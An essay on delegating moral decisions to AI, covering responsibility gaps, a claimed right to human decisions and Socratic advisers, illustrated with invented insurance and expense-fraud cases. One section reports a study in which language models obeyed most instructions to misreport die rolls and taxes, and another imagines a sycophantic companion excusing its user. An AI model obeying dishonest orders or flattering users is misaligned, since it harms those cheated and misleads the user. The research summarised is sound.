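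Priests, teachers and newspaper columnists have always influenced other people's values too. But a columnist gives everyone the same advice in public, so a reader who thinks it cruel can write in and say so. A chatbot advises each person privately, in different words. If it consistently undervalued promises to old people, each family would see only its own conversation. Someone would have to compare thousands of conversations to see the pattern, and at present mainly the company that runs the chatbot can do that.

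## Letting machines decide: responsibility and the claim to a human decision

A person who gets bad moral advice from a chatbot can notice the mistake before acting on it, but delegation removes that chance. If the daughter tells a program to do whatever is right for her father, she judges only that the program should decide, and nobody judges whether he should move. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports that people already let software decide how a car drives, where their money goes and whom to hire or fire.

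### The case for delegation

An early argument for moral machines comes from *Towards the Ethical Robot*, a 1991 workshop paper by the computer scientist Gips. He pointed out that a strict utilitarian about to eat in a restaurant should ask whether the money would do more good feeding starving children. Hardly anyone can live like that, but Gips thought a robot could.

He wrote the value of an outcome as a sum over everyone it affects:

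value = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here *p* is how well a person fares and *w* is how much that person counts. An egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, and most people give their families extra weight. A machine has no family or career to favour, so it could keep the weights equal, as utilitarianism requires.

But someone has to choose the weights. An insurer's program that put all the weight on the company's profit wouldn't be impartial, even though it would apply the same rule to every customer and never get tired or angry. Gips wondered whether people would like living among robot saints, and suggested that such a machine might serve best as an adviser.

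In *Homo sapiens 2.0*, Dietrich blames much human wrongdoing on evolution, which left people with a strong preference for their own kin and group. He thinks machines without that past could be morally better, provided they had sympathy, which he expects a conscious machine to develop once it grasps that others matter as it does. He concludes that people should build such machines and then let humanity die out. Someone can accept his account of human prejudice without accepting that conclusion.

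Current machines do have a kind of human past, because they learn from records of what people have written and done. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), discusses COMPAS, an American program that estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend. It was more likely to wrongly rate black people as high risk and white people as low risk, though its owner disputes many of the criticisms. The data carried the effects of people's evolved loyalty to their groups, even though the program had no such loyalty itself.

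A more modest case for delegation requires only that machines do less harm than the people they replace. Practical Ethics' *Would you hand over a moral decision to a machine?* quotes Rosa Brooks, a law professor and former Pentagon official, who thought computers might turn out to be much better than people at deciding who should live and die. If so, she thought, the hard question would be whether people could ethically refuse to let computers decide.

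To answer her, we have to weigh mistakes as well as count them, because some are much worse than others. If people get 1% of decisions wrong and a machine 0.01%, the machine does less harm unless its average mistake is more than 100 times as bad. That can happen, as in a case Practical Ethics describes, where two pricing programs reacted to each other until a book about flies cost $23 million, a mistake no human bookseller would make.

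### Should anyone build artificial moral agents?

An *artificial moral agent* is a machine that reasons about moral questions and acts without human input at the time. Researchers have given several reasons for building such machines, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins reject all of these reasons.

| Reason for building them | Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's reply |
|---|---|
| They are inevitable | Machines will work in hospitals and armies, but people can keep the moral decisions |
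| They would prevent harm | Lawnmowers have guards and lifts have door sensors, so dangerous machines need safety features, not morals |
| Complex machines are unpredictable and must govern themselves | People can limit where they use them. Nobody can predict the next move of a program that plays Go, and it does no harm |
| The public would trust them | It is inconsistent to call a machine unpredictable and ask people to trust it |
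| They could refuse immoral orders | A refusal may itself be wrong, and it limits people's freedom |
| They would reason better than people | Nobody could tell without a known standard of moral truth |
| Building them would teach people about morality | Ethical theories have little to do with how people actually reason |

The reply about safety features works for lawnmowers but not for a program that decides whose medical treatment to pay for. The harm there comes from the decision itself, so a physical guard can't prevent it. Limiting the settings in which a machine operates is also harder now that companies sell general-purpose agents, which are useful because people can give them almost any task.

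Van Wynsberghe and Robbins illustrate the danger of a machine's refusal with a woman who has been drinking at home when her partner becomes violent. She runs to her car, but it detects alcohol on her breath and won't start. The example is a good argument against a rigid rule, but it could equally support building a more competent machine that would take her reason for driving into account.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason about ethics, at least until researchers have better reasons for making them. Their demand for a standard of moral truth is persuasive in disputed cases like the father's promise, but a hospital can tell that fewer patients are dying of missed diagnoses without settling whether utilitarianism is true.

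### Less evil or more agency

Berber (2023), in *Automated decision-making and the problem of evil*, supposes that machines come to make clearly fewer wrong decisions than people. People could then reduce the evil in the world by handing over their most serious decisions, but they would largely stop acting as moral agents. The philosopher John Danaher, whom she cites, thinks they would be left "rubber-stamping" the machines' decisions. Berber adds that many might welcome this, since hard moral decisions bring stress and the risk of guilt.

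She compares this choice with the old theological problem of why a perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow evil. One traditional answer is that God could have prevented evil only by denying people free will, and that free will is valuable enough to justify allowing evil. If that is right, perhaps people should also keep their moral agency and accept the harm that comes with it.

The comparison gives little support to keeping human decisions. Even people who accept the theological answer don't apply it to one another. Nobody thinks a police officer should let a mugging continue to preserve the mugger's free will. Similarly, if a doctor's bad judgement would kill a patient, the value of the doctor's agency does little to make up for the death.

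Berber also points out that people already give up some agency to the law. Someone cheated by a neighbour is not allowed to punish the neighbour himself, and most people consider this progress. But a court consists of people, who can explain their verdict and answer for it. The example supports delegating decisions to someone less biased, but does not show whether a machine could take that role.

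Berber doesn't settle the dilemma but suggests considering it separately for each use. People might accept automated decisions that save hundreds of lives and refuse those that only increase profits. This seems right, because people can hand over some decisions without losing all their agency. A doctor who lets a program read scans still has to decide with the patient what to do about a tumour.

### Setting a dial instead of telling a lie

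The less-evil argument assumes that people would use machines to decide well. Köbis and colleagues tested what people do when they can profit from a machine's dishonesty.

In their first study, 597 Americans saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported. The true total was 35 and the highest possible was 60, so the most anyone could gain by lying was 25 cents. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had to instruct a machine in one of three ways.

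| Method | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Rules | Told the machine what to report for each number rolled | About 75% |
| Examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports to train the machine | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study with 801 people made the machine optional. About half used it, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

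Köbis and colleagues think people cheat less when cheating forces them to see themselves as dishonest. To cheat by writing rules for a machine, someone has to enter an instruction such as "if the die shows 1, report 6", whereas turning a dial towards profit lets them cheat without putting the lie into words.

The figure for the dial probably exaggerates the difference. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the accurate end counted as honest, so people who turned it at random would have counted as honest 14% of the time. Carelessness can't be the whole explanation, since about three quarters of the people who wrote rules took the trouble to enter honest ones. But some people may have chosen a middle setting as a vague compromise, without thinking of it as cheating. A fairer comparison would give each method the same share of honest options.

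In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, as they would to a chatbot. They judged that about 25% of their instructions asked for some cheating, while independent raters put the figure at 40%. People asked for no more cheating from machines than from human agents. In a fourth study, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their income, which was taxed at 35% for the Red Cross. On average, they wanted machines to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents 85.0%. People were therefore almost as willing to ask another person to cheat as to ask a machine, and the greater danger seems to lie in controls that let them avoid asking.

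### Who obeys a dishonest order?

Köbis and colleagues then gave the instructions to human and machine agents. The human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the orders to cheat as much as possible, depending on the task, even though they earned more if they complied. Four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) carried out about 95% of such orders in the die task and 60% in the tax task. The difference remained when the human agents received the instructions meant for machines and the machines received those meant for humans.

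In the die task, 55 of the 390 people ordered the machine to cheat fully. If human agents had obeyed 40% of those orders, 22 people would have got their money dishonestly. Three of the models obeyed 98% of the orders, or about 54. Dishonesty can therefore more than double even if nobody's intentions get worse, and it will grow further if people delegate more often because machines make it easy.

Reminders helped, but gentler ones did little in the die task, where most of the models kept cheating after a general message that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity. An explicit ban on misreporting the die rolls worked best, especially when placed at the end of the user's own instructions. Such a ban is hard to rely on in practice, because someone has to foresee each kind of cheating, and a user who wants to cheat has no reason to add it.

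These models are old, and later ones may refuse more often. The stakes were also tiny, and a person who would lie for 25 cents might not commit fraud. But the results show a gap in the case for delegation. Gips wanted robots to behave like ethical equals, and dismissed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, one of which requires obedience, as "laws for slaves". The models in these studies behaved more like Asimov's obedient robots. A company that replaces its clerks with such machines may get rid of the clerks' prejudices, but it also loses anyone who would have refused a dishonest order.

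### A refused insurance claim

The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury uses the term *moral outsourcing* for shifting the blame for a decision onto a machine. Suppose the father breaks his hip. His surgeon recommends six weeks of rehabilitation, without which he probably won't walk again, but the insurer's program denies coverage. The reason given in the letter is that the treatment is "not medically necessary". His daughter wants to know why coverage was denied and who is to blame.

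| Whom she asks | What they can explain | Why they say they aren't to blame |
|---|---|---|
| The employee on the phone | What the screen shows | "I didn't make the decision" |
| The doctor who signed the refusal | The medical facts, if he read the file | "The system is more accurate than I am" |
| The insurer's managers | Why they bought the program and what they told it to aim for | "We never saw your father's claim" |
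| The developers | How they built and tested it | "The insurer chose how to use it" |
| The regulator | The standard it had to meet | "It made fewer mistakes than people did" |

She could also ask the program to explain its answer. The explanation might be clear, but a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. Blaming the program would achieve little, since it can't feel guilty, pay compensation or lose its job.

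Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*. *Responsibility and automated decision making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) observes that it is hard to make a clear case against either the institution that uses such a system or the people who built it, though it is tempting to blame one or the other. Berber sets out the best-known argument for the gap, by Andreas Matthias: people aren't responsible for what they can't control, and nobody controls what a self-learning machine does, so nobody is responsible for it.

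The argument overlooks the control people had earlier. A man who lets a dangerous dog off its lead can't control whom it bites, but he is responsible for the bite because he could have kept it on the lead. The insurer's managers chose to let a program refuse claims, and they could have tested how often it refused people who needed treatment. If they told it to cut costs by 10%, they did much the same as the participants who turned the dial towards profit. That goal made it likely that the program would refuse people who needed treatment, even though the managers never ordered anyone to stop an old man from walking.

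Berber's stronger point is that many people contribute to the result, so each can feel their part was too small to matter. This makes it hard to divide the blame afterwards, but a law or contract could assign responsibility in advance. It could require the insurer to name a manager who answers for every automated refusal, explains it on request and pays if it was wrong. The manager would then have a good reason to find out what the program was doing.

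Holding the doctor who signs the refusals responsible would be worse. If he has two minutes for each file and his employer discourages disagreement, he can't really decide anything. Susienka quotes a Council of Europe report by Karen Yeung, which warns that people in such positions become "moral crumple zones" who take the blame for a system they only partly control, as the front of a car takes the force of a crash.

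### Bearing the weight of a decision

Suppose the insurer names a responsible manager and the program's refusals are always correct. Susienka thinks that something would still be wrong. Her argument concerns decisions that change a person's life, such as a long prison sentence or a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment, especially where the person deciding already has duties towards the one affected, as judges and doctors do. It runs roughly as follows:

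1. Everyone is entitled to *recognition respect*, the respect owed to people simply because they are human moral agents.
2. When a decision will change someone's life, this respect requires somebody to bear its moral weight. That person must endorse the decision for this individual, knowing what it will mean for them.
3. A machine can't do this. It isn't self-conscious, and it doesn't share the human vulnerability that makes compassion possible.
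4. So leaving such a decision to a machine fails to respect the person, even if a human expert would have decided the same way.

Susienka adds that delegation diminishes the people who delegate. A judge who has to sentence the man in front of her may begin to doubt the law itself. Susienka mentions people who refused to obey the American Fugitive Slave Act, and juries that acquit because they think a law is unjust. Delegating the decision to a program removes that occasion for doubt, even if the program accurately predicts how courts will apply the law.

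She concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should debate which ones. Pope Leo XIV took a related position in a speech to AI scientists on 30 October 2026. According to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*, he said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, and that giving AI systems legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. AFP (2026) reports that he wanted the people who develop AI agents to be clearly responsible for what the agents do. In the insurance case, holding the developers responsible shouldn't excuse the managers who set the program's goal.

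Susienka's argument allows machines to advise on a decision. A doctor could read the program's recommendation, examine the father, agree that rehabilitation wouldn't help him and tell the family so himself. He would then bear the weight of the decision, even though a machine had suggested it. She objects to someone merely reporting what the machine concluded, and doubts that busy professionals would do much more.

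One of her supporting arguments is weak. She complains that a machine would judge her by statistics about similar people, and that a probability is no evidence about an individual case. But if 90 of 100 patients like the father walked again after rehabilitation, that is a good reason to expect that he will too. His surgeon reasons in the same way. Susienka is right that he deserves someone who checks whether he differs from those 100 patients, but that person should still take the statistics into account.

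### When the human decision is worse

Suppose instead that a doctor at the insurer reads the father's file carefully, worries about it overnight and refuses a claim that the program would have approved. The father never walks again. A person felt responsible for the decision, but the father's daughter could fairly object that respecting him also meant taking the trouble to get the answer right. If the insurer knew that the program made fewer mistakes and chose not to use it, it treated his ability to walk as less important than a dignified procedure.

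Human decisions don't guarantee recognition either. A judge who deals with forty defendants in a morning may barely look at them. Susienka concedes that people whom officials have treated with contempt for years might prefer a machine, and she doesn't want to stop them. She also accepts that a machine may sometimes be the best option overall, but claims that something is lost even then. Someone could agree with her and still think that the father's ability to walk matters more.

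If the right to a human decision exists for the benefit of the person affected, that person should be able to give it up. The insurer could let the father choose whether a human or a machine decides. But he could choose sensibly only if he knew how often each made mistakes, and if the insurer didn't make him wait three months for a human.

Another option is to let the program approve claims but not refuse them. In an invented example, 600 of 1,000 claims are justified. People wrongly refuse 10% of the justified claims, and the program wrongly refuses 4%. Both wrongly approve 5% of the unjustified ones. When people review the claims that the program would refuse, they approve half of the justified ones.

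| Who decides | Justified claims refused | Unjustified claims approved |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 20 |
| The program | 24 | 20 |
| The program approves, and people decide the rest | 12 | 39 |

Every refusal then comes from a person, and fewer people lose treatment they need. The reviewers read 404 files instead of 1,000, so they can spend more than twice as long on each. The insurer pays for 19 more unjustified claims, which seems a reasonable price.

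The same rule would be riskier in a criminal court, where a program could release defendants but only a judge could imprison them. The extra mistakes would be releases of dangerous people, and the harm would fall on their victims. In both settings, the rule depends on reviewers judging each case for themselves. If the insurer's doctors sign whatever the program proposes, 24 people will wrongly lose their treatment, as many as if the program had decided alone.

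## Advisers designed to make people reason

A doctor who signs whatever a program proposes adds nothing to the decision, and the same is largely true of someone who accepts all of a chatbot's moral advice. Several philosophers and computer scientists have tried to design advisers that leave more of the reasoning to people. Their designs differ mainly in how much of it the machine does.

An invented case shows the differences. Nadia checks expense claims at a small charity. She notices that her colleague Marek has claimed £120 for four taxi rides, though he took the bus. The charity dismisses anyone it catches cheating on expenses. Marek has two young children, and last year he did Nadia's work as well as his own while she was ill. She can report him, tell him to repay the money and own up, or say nothing.

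### An adviser that applies the user's own principles

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) describe software that would work out what a person should do by her own principles. They think people often fall short of their own standards because they lack information, let emotions distort their judgement or fail to do what they judge to be right. In one of their examples, outbreaks of plague in the 1990s led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which made more people ill and killed more, did not.

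Giubilini and Savulescu modelled their adviser on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Firth's observer gives everyone the same verdict, whereas their adviser would tell Nadia only what she ought to do *if* she holds certain principles.

Nadia would start by answering questions about what she considers right in various situations. The adviser would infer her principles from her answers, store them and rank her options by how well they fit. One simple way to do this is to give each principle a weight and each option a score out of 10:

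| Option | Honesty (weight 5) | Loyalty (weight 3) | Fair punishment (weight 2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report Marek | 10 | 0 | 2 | 54 |
| Tell him to repay and own up | 6 | 8 | 9 | 72 |
| Say nothing | 0 | 10 | 5 | 40 |

With these invented numbers, the adviser would recommend telling Marek to repay. If Nadia had given honesty a weight of 8 and the other principles 1 each, reporting him would come first, with 82 points against 65.

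Nadia has to state her principles and decide whether to follow the advice, but the machine makes much of the moral judgement in between, such as giving a quiet repayment 6 out of 10 for honesty. In Howell's terms this is derivative deference, in which the adviser does the weighing based on her values.

The design is better at correcting biased human judgement than at preventing dependence. Suppose Nadia reported a temporary worker in the spring for a false claim of £90. A consistent adviser would recommend treating Marek the same way unless she could name a relevant difference between them. If she typed "I like him", she might see that it was a weak reason.

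An adviser that applies people's principles will also apply their bad ones. Giubilini and Savulescu want experts to build in "moral filters" so that it would never advise killing or stealing, for instance. They accept that this would make it unreliable in the rare cases where such acts are justified. But the filters would miss most ordinary bad principles. "Never inform on a friend", for example, sounds harmless enough when the friend has committed a £120 fraud, but the adviser would also apply it to a fraud of £120,000.

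Giubilini and Savulescu expect surprising advice to make people reconsider their principles. A utilitarian whose adviser tells her to give away half her income might settle on a third, or decide that she isn't a utilitarian after all. Nadia, dismayed at being advised to report Marek, might realise that loyalty matters more to her than she had said. This is real moral reflection, but it happens only when the advice is unwelcome. If her principle is never to inform on a friend and the adviser tells her to say nothing, she has no reason to reconsider that principle.

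Landes, Voinea and Uszkai add in *Rage against the authority machines* (2024) that people tend to think their own moral values are better than other people's. People may also feel that they did their moral thinking when they set up the adviser, and defer to it from then on.

### Questions in place of a verdict

In 2020 Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a *Socratic* assistant, after the Greek philosopher Socrates, who questioned people about their beliefs. They objected that someone could follow Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser without understanding how her values led to its recommendation. If it stopped working, she might decide no better than before. Their assistant would have no preset values, whether from the user or from experts, and would leave the conclusion to her. As Landes, Voinea and Uszkai describe it, it would help in five ways, which might go like this for Nadia:

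- It would check her facts. How does she know that Marek took the bus?
- It would clarify her terms. When she calls the fraud "minor", does she mean the amount or the harm?
- It would look for inconsistencies. She has said that rules should apply to everyone, and also that Marek shouldn't lose his job.
- It would look for bias. Would she be as forgiving if he hadn't helped her last year?
- Once she had decided, it would help her carry out the decision, perhaps with examples of how other people had raised such a matter with a colleague.

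Nadia does the weighing herself, which is the practice Vallor fears people will lose. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, argues that AI could improve people morally more than human teaching does, but only if it aims to strengthen their ability to decide for themselves rather than influence their behaviour directly.

The assistant is also less exposed to the objection that machines are unreliable, because it gives no verdict that could be wrong. But some of the questions Lara and Deckers suggest, such as "Are you aware that both assertions are contradictory?", contain claims. Nadia's two statements about Marek aren't contradictory, because she may think both that everyone should follow the rules and that dismissal is too harsh a penalty for anyone who breaks this one. If she trusts the machine's logic more than her own, a mistaken question could make her give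 up a sensible view.

Questions can steer people even if each one is fair. An assistant might ask Nadia how Marek's children would manage, what he did for her last year and whether he should lose his career over £120. Another might ask what the charity's donors would think, who pays when staff cheat and whether Marek has done it before. She could easily reach opposite conclusions after the two conversations and think each was entirely her own.

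In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, the chatbot that shifted people's moral ratings for two weeks ended every reply with an open-ended question. An adviser can therefore ask many questions and still push people in a direction chosen in advance. But the chatbot also supplied arguments, and the comparison chatbot, which kept to subjects such as cats and dogs, ended its replies with open-ended questions too, so the experiment can't show how far questions alone would move anyone. Nadia could protect herself a little by asking what questions someone who disagreed with her would want her to answer.

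Socratic questioning is a poor choice when a delay could hurt someone else. If Marek had been faking the safety checks on the charity's minibus, an adviser that recognised the danger should tell Nadia to report him immediately, and help her think about loyalty only after the brakes had been repaired.

### Inspiration and authority

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai support the Socratic assistant but explain its value differently. They distinguish *authority machines*, whose advice people take at face value, from *inspiration machines*, which help people work something out for themselves. In their example, Sonja and Rahij are deciding whether to go for a walk. If Rahij says that it is raining and Sonja believes him, she is relying on him. If he points at the window, she turns round and sees the rain herself.

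The machine inspires Nadia only if she examines what it tells her, so this distinction doesn't depend on whether it asks or tells. She would probably hear the question "Are you sure you want to let him get away with it?" as an instruction. If the machine told her that she should report Marek because small frauds grow, she might treat this as a claim to test, and check whether his have grown.

By that standard, Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser could also inspire a thoughtful user. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai still class it as an authority machine, because it recommends actions without pushing people to question their values. That is slightly unfair to a design meant to make people reflect when its advice surprised them. But it is reasonable to expect most users to treat the adviser as an authority, because in the laptop experiments, adding good reasons to a recommendation did not clearly make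 it more persuasive.

One advantage of inspiration is that it can come from a source that knows nothing. Rahij often jokes that Sonja, a biologist, has messed up the statistics in her latest paper. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake. Similarly, a language model doesn't need to understand fraud to suggest to Nadia that the charity's rule of automatic dismissal may be the real problem. This is a good reply to the unreliability objection when it comes to advice, because a machine could be useful to her even if it were unfit to solve moral problems itself.

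This reply is limited, because Nadia can check a moral suggestion only with her own judgement, whereas Sonja can check her statistics against established methods. If gratitude to Marek is distorting that judgement, Nadia may accept a bad excuse as easily as a good reason.

People also have to take a suggestion seriously before it can inspire them. Sonja usually laughs at Rahij's joke, but she would check her work if the same remark came from Billy, a colleague with training in statistics. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai conclude that an inspiration machine needs enough credibility for people to consider its points, but not so much that they stop thinking. Nadia would still defer to such a machine about which points deserve her time. That is less worrying than deferring to it about the conclusion, since she can reject a point once she has examined it, but it gives the machine some control over what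 she never considers.

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai also think people owe it to one another to reason for themselves. They draw on the philosopher Fileva, who argues that a community governs itself morally through its members' judgement, so anyone who merely defers free-rides on the others. If everyone at the charity accepted a machine's advice that Marek must go, perhaps nobody would ask whether the rule was fair.

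For these three philosophers, moral improvement must include better motives, such as a greater willingness to make sacrifices for others. Questions may not improve motives. Nadia might conclude that she should speak to Marek, then avoid him all week because the conversation would be awkward. The philosophers expect Socratic dialogue to improve motives indirectly, by making people more sensitive to what is at stake. This is a psychological prediction that only experiments could confirm.

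They also approve of iSAGE, a proposed language model that would learn from a person's past decisions and act as her "digital ethical twin". It might show Nadia that she has been harsher with temporary staff than with friends, and leave her to decide what to do about that. But she could just as easily ask it what she would normally do and then do it. She would then be deferring to a copy of herself that includes any faults in her earlier decisions.

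### Explaining a decision

Dorobantu and Wilks (2019), in *Moral Orthoses*, propose software that would mainly explain actions, suggesting why a person or another machine acted as they did. The term comes from medicine, where an orthosis, such as a brace, supports part of the body, while a prosthesis replaces a missing part.

Dorobantu and Wilks think people need this help because they have poor access to their own motives. They cite the philosopher David Hume, who called reason "the slave of the passions", and argue that the true causes of human actions are about as hard to see as those of a machine-learning system's outputs. People still need explanations to live together. When someone behaves badly, a court looks for the motives and desires that best explain what they did.

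Suppose Nadia says nothing about the taxi fares and still feels uneasy three months later. Her software companion, which has talked to her for years, suggests possible reasons for her silence. She may have been repaying Marek for his help, thought dismissal too harsh, or feared that her colleagues would call her an informer. She has to decide which reason is true and whether it justifies her silence. If it was fear, she can watch for that fear next time.

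This supports moral understanding without giving her a verdict to defer to. It would also help her answer for her decision if her manager asked. She could also use it before deciding, by asking what would explain her keeping quiet.

But Nadia can't look up the right answer, and she will be tempted to choose the kindest one. A sycophantic companion would tell her that she had been loyal. In court, a lawyer for the other side would challenge that story, but nobody does so in a private conversation. Dorobantu and Wilks compare their proposal to keeping a journal, which can also reveal hidden motives. But a companion might suggest motives that she never had, which a journal doesn't do.

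Their companion would also store much of what its owner had revealed about herself, perhaps including confessions, because such material helps to explain her actions. If Marek's fraud grew, the charity's lawyers might want the companion's record that Nadia had known about it since March. Dorobantu and Wilks also imagine the companion as permanently attached to its owner, whereas a patient can often take off a brace once the leg has healed. Someone who always needed the companion to tell her why she had acted would depend on it in a new way.

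### What experiments have compared

The best test of these designs would compare a chatbot that asks questions with one that gives answers, then measure how well people reason about morality on their own. Each experiment described here covers only part of that test.

*Beyond argumentation*, a working paper, reports two preregistered experiments with 5,000 participants on disputed American policies. In both, an AI held a Socratic dialogue with some participants, prompting them to set out arguments for their position. The other participants in the first experiment wrote down their reflections, used an AI to regulate their emotions or had an AI correct their grammar. People with extreme views on gun regulation based on mental health became more moderate after the dialogue than after the other tasks. The second experiment compared the dialogue only with grammar correction, and covered abortion,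 handguns and identity checks for voters. Extreme views again became more moderate, most of all on abortion, and people donated more across party lines. A month later, the effects had only partly lasted.

People considered more points of view in the conversations, but their arguments did not get better. Considering other points of view is part of moral competence, so this is a partial success for Socratic dialogue. Moderation is harder to count as a success, because the extreme view is sometimes right. None of the comparison activities used a chatbot that recommended a position, so the experiments can't show whether asking people questions works better than giving them answers.

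A study of another system came closer to measuring moral skills. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) describes group discussions about the ethics of design decisions, in which AI agents played roles. Afterwards, participants scored higher on survey measures of how well they noticed ethical issues and reasoned about consequences. The gain was larger for noticing issues, which some language models do poorly. But comparing scores before and after the discussions can't rule out that people would have improved as much after a good discussion without AI.

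*LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing* (2026) directly compared asking questions with giving answers, though in mathematics. People revised problems they had written, with help from a system that either showed them how to improve the wording or asked them questions about it. Revision took about twice as long with the questions, with a 95% range of 1.3 to 3.3 times. People rated the system that showed them improvements as more practical, but the differences in enjoyment and workload were not significant. The extra time matters for any future test with moral problems, because if people reason better after 20 minutes of questions than after 10 minutes of reading advice, the additional thinking time might explain the whole improvement.

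The kind of question matters too. *Is That Clear?* (2026) distinguishes questions that make people reason about an answer from clarifying questions, which are asked before the answer to establish what people want. It cites earlier research in which the first kind helped people spot flawed claims. It also cites research in which explanations could make people rely more on a model's answers, and explanations and sources could make them less willing to ask further questions. Many of the questions in Giubilini and Savulescu's design are clarifying ones. For example, "How much does loyalty matter to you?" helps the machine advise Nadia but doesn't make her produce a reason, as "Why should loyalty count here?" would.

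None of these experiments measured whether people reason better about morality after using a chatbot that asks questions than after using one that gives answers. The closest evidence on lasting skill comes from the mathematics exam in Turkey, where a chatbot that gave hints largely avoided the harm done by one that gave answers.

A suitable experiment wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could randomly assign people to discuss cases like Nadia's with a chatbot that asks questions, discuss them with one that gives advice, or write about them alone for the same length of time. Two weeks later, everyone would judge new cases without help, and raters who didn't know which group each person had been in would mark their reasons. Some of the new cases should need a firm answer, so that people couldn't score well just by seeing both sides.

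### Competing with a quick answer

A questioning adviser would do little good if people switched to another app. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai concede that their proposal goes against the usual purpose of digital assistants, which is to make choices easier. Moral reasoning is tiring, and having one's inconsistencies pointed out can be infuriating. The people who kept using such an adviser would probably be those who needed it least, because they already liked to think things through.

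As a compromise, a chatbot could ask Nadia for her view and her main reason, then give its own. Suppose that out of 100 people, 20 would put up with an adviser that only asked questions and 70 would put up with the compromise. The compromise would then do more good overall if each user got more than about 29% of the benefit of the purely Socratic version. Nadia would also have an independent judgement to compare with the machine's, which she wouldn't have if she read its answer first. Some people would type a careless sentence to reach the answer sooner, and the chatbot could do little to stop them.

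For most people, the developers of general chatbots will decide how much of this happens. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude publicly set out how each company wants its models to behave. Sharma and colleagues favour a rule that models should leave value judgements to the user, but that rule would allow very different replies to Nadia. A chatbot could list the considerations on both sides, ask her why she hesitates, or recommend that she speak to Marek first and add that she may disagree. She makes the final decision in each case, but only the question requires her to come up with a reason. To protect people's reasoning as well as their right to decide, a developer would also need to specify when the chatbot should ask questions before it answers and when, as with the minibus, it should answer straight away.
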